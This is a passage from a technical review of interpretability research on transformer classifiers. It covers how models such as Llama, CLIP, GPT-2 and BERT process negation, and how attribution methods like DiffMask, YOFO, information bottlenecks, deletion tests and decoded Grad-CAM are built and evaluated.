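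Something in the models therefore responded to "not", and something else outweighed it. Zhou and colleagues looked for the second part by switching off attention in the upper layers. Above a chosen layer, they allowed the last position of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word, to draw only on itself and on the first token, which carries no meaningful information. The position could then receive nothing more from "amphibian" or any other word. Accuracy on the negated prompts rose in all six models:

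| Model | Layers | Accuracy without "not" | Accuracy with "not" | With "not", upper attention off | Off from layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 32 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 67.8% | 17 |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 32 | 96.3% | 45.2% | 65.9% | 18 |
| OLMo-2 | 32 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 68.7% | 21 |
| Gemma-2 | 42 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 66.1% | 27 |
| Qwen2.5 | 28 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 65.4% | 23 |
| Qwen3 | 36 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 64.2% | 28 |

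The gains are somewhat overstated, because the table reports each model's best layer, chosen on the same prompts used to measure the gains. About a third of the answers remained wrong. But accuracy on the prompts without "not" had almost reached its normal level by the chosen layer, so the intervention did not simply fix some errors by introducing others. Zhou and colleagues conclude that attention heads in the middle and upper layers form a shortcut that links "amphibian" to "frog" and bypasses the negation. Across OLMo-2 checkpoints from different stages of pre-training, accuracy on negated prompts first dropped sharply and then recovered. This pattern fits a bias acquired early in training better than it fits guessing.

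The other route processes the negation. Zhou and colleagues traced it mainly in Llama-3.1-8B, in several steps:

1. Attention in the early layers carries information about "not" to the position of the negated word. A probe on the hidden states at "amphibian" could tell with almost perfect accuracy by layer 4 whether "not" came before it.
2. Attention around layer 14 carries the combined meaning to the last position. Switching off the last position's attention in a few layers around this depth made accuracy on negated prompts drop sharply. Doing the same around layer 17 raised it, which places the shortcut only a few layers higher.
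3. Feed-forward parts at roughly layers 17 to 25 turn the result into a preference for particular words.

The evidence for step 1 comes only from a probe, but the evidence for step 2 is causal. Replacing the middle layers' attention outputs with those from the prompt without "not" also reversed answers that had been correct.

It was disputed whether the information moved at layer 14 only suppresses words related to "amphibian" or represents "not an amphibian" and so promotes other animals. Zhou and colleagues applied the logit lens to the attention outputs of layers 10 to 18 and had another language model judge the ten most promoted words at each layer. For "not gas", the outputs promoted "solid", and for "not in Asia", "America". The judge found at least one such word for more than 80% of the prompts, while words related to the negated concept were among the most suppressed for more than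 30%. Both mechanisms seem to operate, and building a representation of the negated phrase seems to be the stronger one. The criterion is lenient, though, since one fitting word among up to 90 was enough. The evidence for step 3 is weaker. Zhou and colleagues manually checked about 20 prompts and found interpretable components that promoted suitable words for only 8.

These models do almost the opposite of correcting an early cue. Information about the negation is available early and the middle layers apply it, but attention a few layers later pushes the answer back towards the wrong word. Also, the misleading cue is "amphibian" rather than the negation word "not". An early readout could therefore be right when the final prediction is wrong, and applying the logit lens at the best layer raised accuracy on negated prompts by 2 to 16 percentage points, depending on the model.

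### From the negation word to the output

How negation moves across positions can be seen more directly in CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image. Its text encoder has twelve layers, but unlike in BERT, each token attends only to earlier tokens, as in GPT-style models. *How and where does CLIP process negation?* (Quantmeyer, Mosteiro and Gatt, 2024) uses the *VALSE* benchmark, in which CLIP has to choose between two captions such as "There are some giraffes" and "There are no giraffes". CLIP chose correctly in 68.6% of cases.

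For a photo of giraffes, the correct caption, with "some", outscores the wrong one, with "no", by an amount d. Quantmeyer and colleagues ran the correct caption, replaced one hidden state with the corresponding state from the wrong caption, and measured the fall in score, d*. They reported the ratio d*/d for every layer and position. If d is 2 and replacing one state lowers the score by 1.5, that state restores 75% of the effect of "no". When the correct caption contained the negation, they swapped the roles of the two captions.

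They analysed the 153 cases that CLIP got right by a clear margin. When the negation was in the wrong caption, nearly the whole effect in layers 0 to 3 (layer 0 is the embeddings) was at the position of "no". At layer 4, the effect at "no" dropped sharply, and an effect appeared at the last two positions, the full stop and the end token. From layer 8, it was concentrated at the end token, which supplies the encoder's output. In the middle layers, no single position restored more than 60%. When the negation was in the correct caption, the pattern was similar, except that the noun after "no" also mattered, especially in the middle layers.

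The attention weights are consistent with this path. Only 8% of the heads attended noticeably more to "no" than to "some", and the most selective one was in layer 4, where the effect moves. But these heads attended to "no" whether or not CLIP chose the right caption, and the strength of their attention hardly correlated with the margin. A heatmap of such a head would therefore highlight "no" in much the same way for correct answers and mistakes.

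Two studies of GPT-2's smallest version, which has twelve layers numbered 0 to 11, disagree about where it handles negation. Hatua (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2*, measured sentiment with a last-layer probe that was 95% accurate. Swapping the activations of a positive word and a negative one had the strongest effect in layers 0 to 3, where the effect varied little with the rest of the sentence. In a second experiment, with 8,000 sentence pairs, Hatua patched the difference between phrases such as "nice" and "not nice". The effect of simple negation peaked at layer 11. Across all kinds of change, layers 8 to 11 accounted for 46% of the total effect, layers 4 to 7 for 39% and layers 0 to 3 for 15%.

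Hatua concludes that GPT-2 detects the sentiment of words early and adjusts it for context late. The evidence is stronger for early detection than for late adjustment. In the 8,000 pairs, replacing a strongly positive word such as "incredible" with "abysmal" also had its largest effect at layer 11, although that change involves no negation or other context. The late peak may partly reflect the position of the probe, because no later layer can weaken a change made at layer 11.

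*Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026) measured the probability of the next word instead. They copied attention outputs at the last position from sentences without negation into sentences with it, and found the largest effects around layers 4 and 5. Setting the most influential heads to zero changed the results, while zeroing random heads had little effect. On a separate set of more natural sentences, however, removing the selected heads moved the average score only from 0.762 to 0.755. The score also counts it as a failure when a word becomes less likely after "not", even when a reader would expect that, as with "France" after "Paris is not the capital of". The experiment can therefore help locate where negation affects the output, but it can't show how often GPT-2 gets negation wrong.

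Together, the two GPT-2 studies don't establish which layer processes negation. They changed different activations and measured different outputs, and a peak at one layer in either study doesn't rule out a contribution from other layers.

### Negation scope in BERT's attention

The closest evidence for BERT itself concerns the scope of a negation, which is the set of words whose meaning the negation affects. In "The plot is not convincing but the cast is great", the scope of "not" includes "convincing" but not "great". A classifier that applies "not" to the whole sentence would get the second half wrong.

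In *How does BERT's attention change when you fine-tune?*, Zhao and Bethard (2020) tested whether words inside a negation word's scope attend mainly to that negation word. They treated each of BERT-base's 144 attention heads as a classifier that marked a token as in scope if the token's largest attention weight fell on the negation word. They scored each head against human annotations of Sherlock Holmes stories using F1, which combines the share of marked tokens that are in scope with the share of in-scope tokens that the head marks.

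Before fine-tuning, the average head scored 9.0 out of 100, and the best, head 4 in layer 8, scored 53.8. Marking every token scores only slightly lower, at 50.7, but just 34.0% of the tokens marked that way are correct, compared with 76.2% of those the head marked. The head's attention also depended far more on whether a token was in the scope than on how far the token was from the negation word. The same head was the best on a second dataset, of reviews.

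They then fine-tuned BERT on marking negation scope and, separately, on a control task in which every word had an arbitrary label. The best head's score rose to 67.7 after the negation training and was 53.1 after the control training. The largest gains were in layers 6 to 10. In the larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa, the average head did not improve more than it did on the control task, so these models may represent scope in some other way.

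The full fine-tuned BERT-base model scored 92.8, far above any single head, so most of its performance must involve more than one head's strongest attention weight. The experiment didn't intervene on the heads, so its results only suggest that BERT-base connects "not" with the words it affects largely in the middle and upper-middle layers. Confirming this would require patching.

### Early prominence and later mistakes

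A layer can apply "not" to another word only if it has access to the information that the text contains "not". At the embeddings, that information exists only at the position of the negation word. In CLIP, it stayed there for three layers in captions that the model classified correctly. State scoring on such a model should therefore highlight "no" at layer 2 even when the model is working correctly.

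An early readout that counts "not" as unfavourable can also be harmless, as in the "not bad" example. A more informative test would add "not" to both "good" and "bad", where it should have opposite effects. If both additions lower the early score for "favourable", the readout at that layer treats "not" as a fixed sign of a bad review. Comparing the final scores for "bad" and "not bad" then shows whether later layers have corrected the cue.

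There seems to be no published count of how often early layers in BERT-style sentiment models misread negation words, or how often later layers correct these errors. Hatua reports the layers at which patches change GPT-2's sentiment, but not whether individual early errors survive. Zhao and Bethard measured attention to negation, but not its effect on a sentiment label. A count would have to compare early and later layers on many real reviews, including enough favourable ones with "not", because a model that always treats the word as unfavourable gets most of the unfavourable ones right.

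## Masks that show when each layer can discard a word

When a misleading word has no effect on a classifier's final label, a researcher can ask how many layers the model needs before its hidden states contain enough information to rule the word out. De Cao and colleagues designed their word-dropping method, DiffMask, to answer this question for existing BERT models. A later system, YOFO, trains BERT itself to delete words as they pass through its layers. Its rationales match human ones well but are weaker evidence about ordinary classifiers.

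### Hindsight bias

DiffMask addresses a problem with erasure, an older technique that looks for the smallest set of words that gives the same output as the whole text. A 25-word sentence has about 34 million possible subsets, so researchers usually approximate the search. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, repeatedly removed the least important word as long as the model's answer stayed the same. On SQuAD, one of their datasets, where the answer to each question is a short span of a given passage, an average of only 2.3 words per question remained. For example, a model still correctly answered "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" when only "did practice Super?" was left. "Broncos" was the first word removed, although the passage also gives another team's practice location. People scored 32 out of 100 on the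 shortened questions and 81 on the full ones.

De Cao and colleagues ran an exact search on the same question with BERT-large. The search kept only the answer, "Stanford University", and discarded the whole question. A model given only "Stanford University" has no other answer to choose, so this result doesn't mean that the model ignored the question when it read the full text. De Cao and colleagues call this problem hindsight bias. The search starts from the final output and finds words that are sufficient for it, even if nothing inside the model indicated that the other words were unnecessary.

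### One vote per layer

In DiffMask, the decision to drop a word has to come from the hidden states. Each layer k, starting with the embeddings as layer 0, gets its own small classifier. For the word at position i, this classifier takes the word's embedding and the hidden state at that position and returns a vote $v_i^{(k)}$, which is 0 to drop the word. It can use information about the rest of the text only if attention has already brought it to that position. The mask for layer ℓ is the product of all the votes up to that layer:

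$$z_i^{(\ell)} = \prod_{k=0}^{\ell} v_i^{(k)}$$

A single zero therefore drops the word at that layer and every later one. Suppose the classifiers at layers 0, 1 and 2 keep "moment" in "Not a dull moment" with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. The probability that the word remains in the text is 0.9 at layer 0, 0.45 at layer 1 and 0.09 at layer 2.

DiffMask replaces the embedding of each dropped word with a learned neutral vector, b, rather than with zeros, which the model may treat as information.

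The classifiers and the replacement vector b have to work for the whole dataset, which protects against hindsight bias. When De Cao and colleagues optimised the masks for hidden states on one review at a time, the method dropped every state at every layer. b had adapted to that review, so the model could produce the same output without any of the original states.

Like other probes, these classifiers don't show what the model does with the information they find. Even if the layer 5 classifier can drop "moment", the word remains in the original run, and later layers may still use it.

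### Fewest words, bounded change

Training looks for the smallest masks that keep ŷ, the output for the masked text, close to the original output y:

$$\min_{\phi,\,b}\ \sum_x \#\{i : z_i \neq 0\} \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad D(y \,\|\, \hat{y}) \le m$$

Here φ stands for the weights of the small classifiers, the sum runs over all texts x, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The bound m was 0.5 for film reviews and 1 for SQuAD, neither of which is very strict. For a classifier with two labels, a divergence of 0.5 would allow the probability of "favourable" to fall from 0.97 to about 0.53. The mask could therefore omit a shortcut cue even if the cue raises that probability from 0.80 to 0.97.

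It is hard to enforce the bound exactly, so De Cao and colleagues turn it into a penalty with an adjustable weight λ (a Lagrangian relaxation):

$$\max_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \min_{\phi,\,b}\ \sum_x \Big[\#\{i : z_i \neq 0\} + \lambda\,\big(D(y \,\|\, \hat{y}) - m\big)\Big]$$

While the outputs differ by more than m, λ grows, which increases the penalty for changing the output. Once they differ by less than m, λ shrinks and the classifiers can drop more words. Because all texts share one λ, the penalty controls the average divergence, and the output for a particular review can still change by more than m.

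A further difficulty is that gradient training needs quantities that change smoothly, whereas a word is either in the text or not. A small change in a classifier's weights usually leaves the number of kept words exactly the same, so the gradient is zero. DiffMask solves this with random votes. The classifier outputs a number γ, and the vote is

$$s = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log u - \log(1-u) + \gamma}{0.2}\right), \qquad v = \max(0,\ 1.2\,s - 0.2)$$

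where u is a random number between 0 and 1 and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The vote is exactly zero whenever s is at most 1/6. From these formulas, the probability of keeping the word is σ(γ + 0.32), which rises smoothly with γ. It is about 16% at γ = −2 and 99.5% at γ = 5, which is roughly where training starts. Starting with almost every word in place helps because the classifiers have not yet learned what to drop.

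Exact zeros are important because a mask that only multiplied an embedding by 0.01 would leave some information about the word, which the model might still use. After training, a word's attribution is the probability that its mask is not zero.

De Cao and colleagues checked the random votes against exact erasure on a small recurrent sentiment model, using sentences of up to 25 words and optimising each one separately. The method found a smallest possible mask for 33% of the sentences, compared with 9% for REINFORCE, an older way to train with random choices. Word by word, the method's masks still agreed fairly well with the exact solutions (an F1 of 81%).

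### A test with known answers

Nobody knows the correct explanation for a real classifier's decisions, so De Cao and colleagues built a small network for which they could work it out. The network takes up to ten digits and decides, for instance, whether they include more 8s than 1s. Its first layer processes each digit together with the two digits in the question but can't count. A recurrent layer then processes the first layer's outputs in order. The network was right more than 99% of the time.

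After the first layer, the hidden states of 8s and 1s were clearly separate from those of the other digits. De Cao and colleagues concluded that this layer filters the digits and the next one counts them. A correct explanation should then divide the credit equally among the states of all the 8s and 1s. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 to about 0.69, to measure how far each method was from this ideal. DiffMask scored 0.00. A method based on information bottlenecks scored 0.18, another that adds noise to the states scored 0.24, and integrated gradients and exact erasure both scored 0.27. Erasure did badly because it always kept a single digit, such as one 8, which is enough to get the same answer.

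This is good evidence that DiffMask can recover a simple filter, but the network is far smaller than BERT and is not a transformer. The ideal explanation also gives equal credit to every state the network needs, which integrated gradients aren't designed to do. The scores come from a variant of DiffMask that masks hidden states and doesn't multiply the votes. For the input digits, De Cao and colleagues report only the pattern, which was the same across the test set. DiffMask kept every digit at the embeddings and only the 8s and 1s after the first layer.

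### Film reviews and questions

The sentiment experiment applied DiffMask to BERT-base with 8,544 training sentences from SST. These include neutral sentences, so the model probably had to choose among five labels, which would help explain its low F1 of 37.9%. Its F1 was 38.3% with 46.3% of the input tokens masked, so it did not need the masked words for its overall performance, although individual labels could still have changed. Five training runs gave similar attributions, with a standard deviation of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

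DiffMask could discard determiners (such as "the"), pronouns and punctuation completely, but it tended to keep adjectives and nouns. It kept strongly positive and negative words through the most layers. These patterns match what people would pick out, but the averages group words by part of speech or sentiment, so they don't give a separate result for "not". DiffMask could also drop [CLS] and the separator from the input, although the hidden states at these positions were the most important in higher layers.

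The SQuAD experiments used BERT-large, which has 24 layers. One passage says that the Broncos practised at Stanford University and stayed at the Santa Clara Marriott. DiffMask could discard "Santa Clara Marriott", a plausible but wrong answer, only after 13 to 16 layers. On average, it dropped conjunctions at the embeddings and prepositions after the first layer, but proper nouns and punctuation only after layer 14. It kept punctuation much longer than in the film reviews, perhaps because knowing where sentences end helps the model find an answer. In the higher layers, DiffMask masked more than 95% of the tokens, yet the share of answers that stayed the same was almost always above 90%.

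When BERT-large answered wrongly, the tokens of the correct answer were still in the mask about 60% of the time. De Cao and colleagues suggest that the model still kept the correct answer as a candidate. This is possible, but the tokens may also stay for other reasons, for example because the wrong answer overlaps with the right one. The mask also has to preserve all the output probabilities, not just the top answer, so it may keep a span that the model ranks second or third. The 60% figure therefore doesn't show that the model ranked the correct answer first at an earlier layer and lower at a later one.

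### Words that cannot return

Because the mask is a product of votes, a word that drops out at one layer stays out at all later ones. DiffMask can show that a model doesn't have enough information to discard a cue until a late layer, but it can't show that a model picks up a cue late. Suppose a classifier doesn't use "not" in the first eight layers, then uses it to determine the label at layer 9. Dropping the word at any layer would change the result, so an accurate mask keeps it from the start, just as it would if the model had relied on the word since layer 1.

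In the variant for hidden states, each layer's mask is independent, so a word's state can be dropped at one layer and kept at a later one. On SQuAD, De Cao and colleagues found that this variant dropped fewer states at layers 2 and 3 than at the embeddings and layer 1. The number of input words kept cannot rise in this way, because their mask is a product across layers.

A late drop is also hard to interpret. Suppose DiffMask keeps "terrible" in the invented review "A terrible title for a wonderful film" up to layer 6 and then drops it. The word may have pushed the early layers towards "unfavourable" until layer 7 connected it with "title". But the same mask could also result if "terrible" never influenced any early label and the model needed seven layers to establish that it was irrelevant. Only the first case is a corrected cue, and distinguishing it from the second requires an early readout.

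Many corrected cues would not drop out. In the earlier two-layer examples, DiffMask would keep "not" at every layer, whether it is a corrected cue ("not bad") or a kept one ("could not look away").

### Later tests of trained masks

*Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals* (2021) tested whether explanations help predict what a model does when the text changes. One set of questions asked, for example, whether two astronauts were both from Germany. The test replaced the nationalities in the passage and recorded whether a RoBERTa model's answer changed. If an explanation of the original text gives the nationalities a high score, the answer should change.

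| Method | Yes/no comparisons | Two-step questions | SQuAD with misleading sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the more common outcome | 52.0% | 56.0% | 52.1% |
| DiffMask | 66.0% | 68.0% | 57.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 72.0% | 72.0% | 61.6% |
| Layer-by-layer attention attribution | 84.0% | 78.0% | 70.0% |

DiffMask came last or nearly last among the explanation methods. The paper attributes this to the high scores that DiffMask gives to many tokens, since it determines only whether to keep a token, not how much the token matters. The first two columns are based on 50 questions each, so the gap between DiffMask and integrated gradients is two or three questions. The best-scoring method was also the one the paper introduced. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a token's inclusion in a DiffMask rationale as a measure of its influence.

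Nalmpantis, Panagiotopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *VISION DIFFMASK*, applied the same votes and penalty to image transformers but combined the votes of all the layers into one mask. Their results show a similar weakness. When they removed the highest-ranked parts of an image first, DiffMask came third of four methods, because its scores were nearly all-or-nothing and did not rank the parts within the important region. When they removed the lowest-ranked parts, the model's output changed less with DiffMask than with any of the other three methods. Training could also fail entirely with an unlucky random start.

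Another objection to trained masks in general is that a model trained on complete inputs may behave unpredictably on masked ones, as Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) point out in *Have We Learned to Explain?*. DiffMask's learned replacement vector may reduce this problem, but BERT never saw texts containing that vector in training. Jethani and colleagues found a worse problem in methods that train the mask and the classifier together. One such method recognised handwritten digits with 96% accuracy from a single pixel, because the choice of pixel had become a code for the answer. DiffMask leaves the classifier unchanged, so the classifier can't learn to read such a code.

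More recent work uses trained masks in other ways. *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias* (2023) uses them to find the parts of a language model that produce gender bias, with one mask for the whole dataset instead of one per text. *What You Read is What You Classify* (2026) trains a network to produce a separate mask for each label of a text classifier, without changing the classifier.

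### YOFO: a classifier that deletes as it reads

*You Only Forward Once* (Jiang, Duan and colleagues, 2023) introduces YOFO, a BERT model that learns to classify a text and delete tokens in the same run. At each layer, a small network selects which tokens to keep, and the model multiplies this selection by the mask from the layer below, so a deleted token can't return, as in DiffMask. The tokens left at the end are the rationale.

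The training loss has three parts. The first rewards correct labels, the second pushes the share of kept tokens at each layer towards a preset target, and the third penalises gaps between kept tokens so that the rationale consists of phrases. In the standard version, the model reads the full text up to a chosen layer, deletes most of the tokens at once, and uses the remaining layers to improve its prediction. It never deletes [CLS]. Setting the deleted tokens' hidden states to zero made training fail badly, so Jiang and colleagues instead stopped other positions from attending to those tokens.

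They tested YOFO on beer reviews of the kind that Lei and colleagues had used, with separate labels for appearance, aroma and palate (how the beer feels in the mouth). People had marked the relevant words in 994 test reviews. YOFO's rationales agreed with these marks better than those of earlier systems, most of which first choose words and then predict the label from those words alone:

| F1 against human rationales | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
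|---|---|---|---|
| Choose words first, using BERT | 82.8 | 73.9 | 63.8 |
| Best earlier published result | 84.5 | 77.3 | 67.4 |
| YOFO | 89.2 | 91.0 | 79.2 |

On hotel reviews, YOFO's F1 was only 52 to 58, although it labelled 98% to 100% of the reviews correctly. The beer test set is also flawed because it has 923 favourable reviews of appearance and only 13 unfavourable ones. A system that always answered "favourable" would be right 98.6% of the time, while YOFO was right 85.6% of the time. The F1 for appearance therefore measures almost only the rationales for favourable labels.

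To find out what each layer contributes, Jiang and colleagues moved the point of deletion through the model and kept about 13% of the tokens each time. They show the results for one review with a favourable label for appearance:

| Layer of deletion (0 to 11) | Words kept |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 / 3 aug 31 / 09 a delicious easy loved |
| 2 | 10 pours a hazy orange delicious beauty |
| 5 | 10 a hazy orange |
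| 9 | pours a hazy orange, and this thing is damn delicious |
| 11 | 10 / 3 / hazy |

With early deletion, the model tends to keep words that express approval, whatever they describe. "Delicious" and "loved" don't describe how a beer looks, but they are shortcut cues for the appearance label because people who like a beer's taste often like its appearance as well. Layers 8 and 9 come closest to the human rationale, and the last two layers match it much less closely.

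The table's rows appear to come from separate models, each trained to delete words at a different layer. "Delicious" is missing at layer 5 and present again at layer 9, which is impossible within a single YOFO model. The rows suggest that a model with little chance to combine words before deletion relies on general praise. They don't show one model starting with this shortcut and correcting it, because a model that deletes at layer 9 may not have relied on general praise at layer 1. Even at layer 9, the rationale includes "damn delicious".

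One version of YOFO was trained with a target only for the last layer, which left open how many tokens each earlier layer would delete. It deleted few tokens in the lower layers, most in the middle layers, and few near the top. This pattern comes from within a single model, but training had pushed that model to delete tokens somewhere.

Jiang and colleagues argue that the early layers fail because tokens haven't exchanged enough information for the model to tell which ones matter, and that the last layers fail because tokens have exchanged so much that their hidden states look alike. To check the second explanation, they trained an ordinary BERT on the appearance labels and compared the hidden states of different tokens within each layer. The similarity rose sharply in the last two layers.

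The [CLS] state may already contain everything the classifier needs by layer 10, which would explain these results at least as well. Deleting the right tokens would then not improve classification, so training would do little to make the model select them. The accuracy figures support this explanation. When the model spread its deletions over layers 3 to 6, its best schedule reached a rationale F1 of 81.1 and labelled 88.0% of the validation reviews correctly. With deletions between layers 9 and 12, one schedule had a rationale F1 of only 42.2 but an accuracy of 90.1%, the same as ordinary BERT.

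YOFO's rationale need not be the basis of its prediction, because [CLS] has taken in information from the full text before the deletion starts. Jiang and colleagues accept this, since they ask only that a rationale support the prediction. They see the separation as an advantage because the model doesn't have to predict from a poor selection of words. In a version of the beer data where good looks and good taste go together more often, YOFO matched human rationales better than the strongest earlier system in eight of nine comparisons. But a rationale without "delicious" doesn't show that the label is independent of that word, which may have influenced [CLS] in the lower layers before it was deleted.

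A year later, the same group revised the deletion step in *MARE* (Jiang, Duan and colleagues, 2024). They describe YOFO's deletion as incomplete because the deleted positions keep collecting information from the remaining ones. MARE blocks attention in both directions and explains several aspects of a review at once. Its average F1 on the beer reviews was 88.8, compared with 86.5 for YOFO. When MARE used YOFO's form of deletion, its F1 for palate fell from 82.0 to 3.9, apparently because information leaked between the aspects.

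Blocking attention in both directions still doesn't remove a word's earlier influence. MARE starts deleting words at layer 9, and by then attention has mixed the hidden states so thoroughly that other positions can hold much of what a deleted word contributed. DiffMask avoids this problem because it replaces the word's embedding and reruns the model from the beginning.

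## Scoring the hidden states of each layer

DiffMask and YOFO only decide whether to keep or remove each word. Other methods score every hidden state at a chosen layer and display the scores as a heatmap over the words. Researchers have evaluated these heatmaps mainly by deleting the highest-scoring words or by comparing the heatmaps with words that people marked. Neither test shows whether an early layer favoured the wrong label. An odd heatmap at an early layer may also come from the method rather than the classifier.

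### Covering a layer with noise

The method in *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers* covers as much of a layer as possible with noise while the classifier still recognises the label. After layer ℓ, it replaces each number x in the hidden states with a mixture:

$$t = \mu x + (1-\mu)\,\varepsilon$$

Here ε is random noise with the same mean and variance as the layer's states, so the layers above receive numbers of the usual size. The weight μ starts at about 0.993, which is almost no noise. The method then adjusts all the weights for one text, in ten training steps that reduce the loss

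$$L = L_{\text{label}} + \beta \, I$$

where L_label is the classifier's loss on a target label and I is the amount of information about the original states that survives the noise. For a single number that lies z standard deviations from the mean, this amount works out as

$$I = -\ln(1-\mu) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1-\mu)^2 + \mu^2 z^2 - 1\big]$$

With z = 1, a number contributes 0 to the score when noise replaces it completely, 0.44 at μ = 0.5 and 2.21 at μ = 0.9. A position's score is the sum of these contributions over the 768 numbers in its state. A high score means the classifier would lose too much if noise covered that state.

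The map depends heavily on β. At β = 10⁻⁷, it highlights most of the text. The weights then stay close to their starting values, so the scores differ mainly because of z, which measures how unusual the numbers are, rather than because of the numbers' effect on the label. The experiments mostly used β = 10⁻⁵.

The scores have no direction, because I is never negative. They also depend on the target label. If a state counts against that label, covering it with noise lowers both parts of the loss, so the state gets a low score however strong its effect. Suppose a classifier wrongly labels "could not look away" as unfavourable because of "not". The map should highlight "not" if the target is the predicted label, but it may not do so if the target is the correct label.

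To test the scores, the paper fine-tuned BERT on several datasets, removed the highest-scoring words from each text, and ran the original classifier on the remaining text. The table shows how much the probability of the target label fell after the top 11% of tokens were removed. IMDB contains film reviews, AG News contains news articles sorted by topic, and RTE is a small inference dataset. LIME, one of the methods compared, fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on randomly altered copies of the text.

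| | IMDB | MultiNLI | AG News | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.011 | 0.106 | 0.008 | 0.012 |
| LIME | 0.038 | 0.244 | 0.033 | 0.014 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.090 | 0.226 | 0.036 | 0.043 |
| Information bottleneck | 0.229 | 0.374 | 0.029 | 0.059 |

The bottleneck did best on every dataset except AG News, where both other methods beat it. Its lead over integrated gradients may be overstated, because the paper used only 10 points on the path, and Sundararajan and colleagues recommend 20 to 300. RTE has only 277 test examples.

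These results come from layer 9, or layer 10 for RTE. In a comparison of all twelve layers on 1,000 IMDB reviews, earlier layers generally gave better rankings, but layers 8 and 9 did even better than layer 1. The paper suggests that the states at layer 1 still represent the sentiment of single words, while layers 8 and 9 hold most of the information needed for the prediction. The mixing of words across positions, which Brunner and colleagues measured, could explain the general decline but not the recovery at layers 8 and 9. The comparison measures how well each layer's scores rank the input words, so it doesn't show at which layer the classifier's label becomes fixed.

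In a favourable IMDB review, "liked" and "intrigued" had the highest scores at most layers. In a MultiNLI pair labelled "contradiction", "never" stood out mostly from layer 7 upwards, so a negation cue can become prominent late. This is surprising if the label depends on "never", because in the lowest layers the information that the word is present is mainly at its own position. Perhaps the other words were enough to predict "contradiction", so the method could cover "never" with noise without affecting the prediction much. This would be a form of hindsight bias, which is a risk because the method fits the noise to one text at a time. Alternatively, the state at "never" may have become more useful by layer 7 because it had absorbed information about the words it negates. One example isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

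### What deletion tests measure

Deletion tests, including comprehensiveness and sufficiency, run a classifier on texts with missing words, a kind of input it did not see in training. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, explain the problem with an extreme case. Suppose a developer trains BERT to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary, and a researcher then measures the importance of "good" by replacing it with the token [MASK]. Because [MASK] never appeared in the sentiment data, the model's output for it depends largely on the starting weights and training settings. If "good" has a 0.95 probability of being positive in two training runs, and [MASK] has 0.90 in one and 0.30 in the other, the measured importance of "good" is 0.05 in the first run and 0.65 in the second, even though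 both models learned the same thing about the word.

Hase and colleagues object that people expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from its data, whereas the score partly reflects chance. They don't rely on the usual objection that a fall in probability may come from the input being unusual. They point out that, for a given trained model, the replacement certainly caused the fall.

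As a remedy, they add a copy of every training text that has the same label but keeps only 5% to 50% of the tokens, chosen at random. Across six datasets, this lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average, made the models much more robust to missing words, and drastically changed the scores of explanations. But it can't fix a test of an existing classifier, because training on these copies produces a different classifier.

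Hase and colleagues also compared explanation methods, including LIME and integrated gradients, with random search under the same computing budget. Only one method, a local search they designed, consistently beat random search. A method can therefore do fairly well on a deletion test by trying many sets of words, without using any information about the model's internal computation.

*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) describes two later tests that try other fixes. ROAR retrains the model after the deletion. ROAD fills the gaps with estimated content, because the shape of the deleted region can itself reveal the class. No replacement seems to be neutral. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) found that, in image models, the replacements that remove information most effectively also make the input unfamiliar to the model fastest.

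The tests can also favour methods that resemble them. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026), which concerns GPT-style models, notes that a method that scores features by setting them to zero should in theory do best on a test that measures changes in probability. Counting how often the predicted label flips may reduce this advantage.

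A more basic limitation for layer-wise rationales is that a deletion test measures only the final output. In the "not bad" example, it therefore gives a high score to a highlight on "not" at either layer, regardless of how the word affected the layer 1 readout.

### Decoding states into words

The bottleneck method assigns each state's score to the word at its position, although the state may contain information from many words. Hou and Castanon (2023), in *Decoding Layer Saliency in Language Transformers*, try to translate the states back into words. They start from Grad-CAM, a method from image recognition. At layer ℓ, it multiplies each number in a hidden state by the gradient of the label's score, adds up the products and sets negative totals to zero, so the result shows only support for the label.

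The translation uses the language-model head, the part of a pre-trained encoder that turns a last hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Suppose the head gives "not" a probability of 60% and "bad" 10% from the state at "not", and gives "not" 20% and "bad" 50% from the state at "bad". If these two states have Grad-CAM scores of 2 and 1, "not" gets a score of 0.6 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.4 and "bad" gets 0.1 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.7. The method ignores the probability the head gives to words outside the text.

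Hou and Castanon tested this on the 872 development sentences of SST with RoBERTa-base. In the "revealing game", they started with a fully masked sentence and uncovered the highest-scoring tokens first. In the "hiding game", they masked those tokens first. Each game's score is the classifier's accuracy averaged over the whole process, so a good explanation has a high revealing score and a low hiding score.

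| | Revealing | Hiding |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.748 | 0.770 |
| Integrated gradients (on RoBERTa-large) | 0.804 | 0.756 |
| Ordinary Grad-CAM, layer 0 | 0.797 | 0.713 |
| Decoded Grad-CAM, layer 5 | 0.832 | 0.640 |
| Decoded Grad-CAM, layer 6 | 0.854 | 0.617 |
| Decoded Grad-CAM, layer 7 | 0.867 | 0.609 |
| Decoded Grad-CAM, layer 8 | 0.836 | 0.660 |

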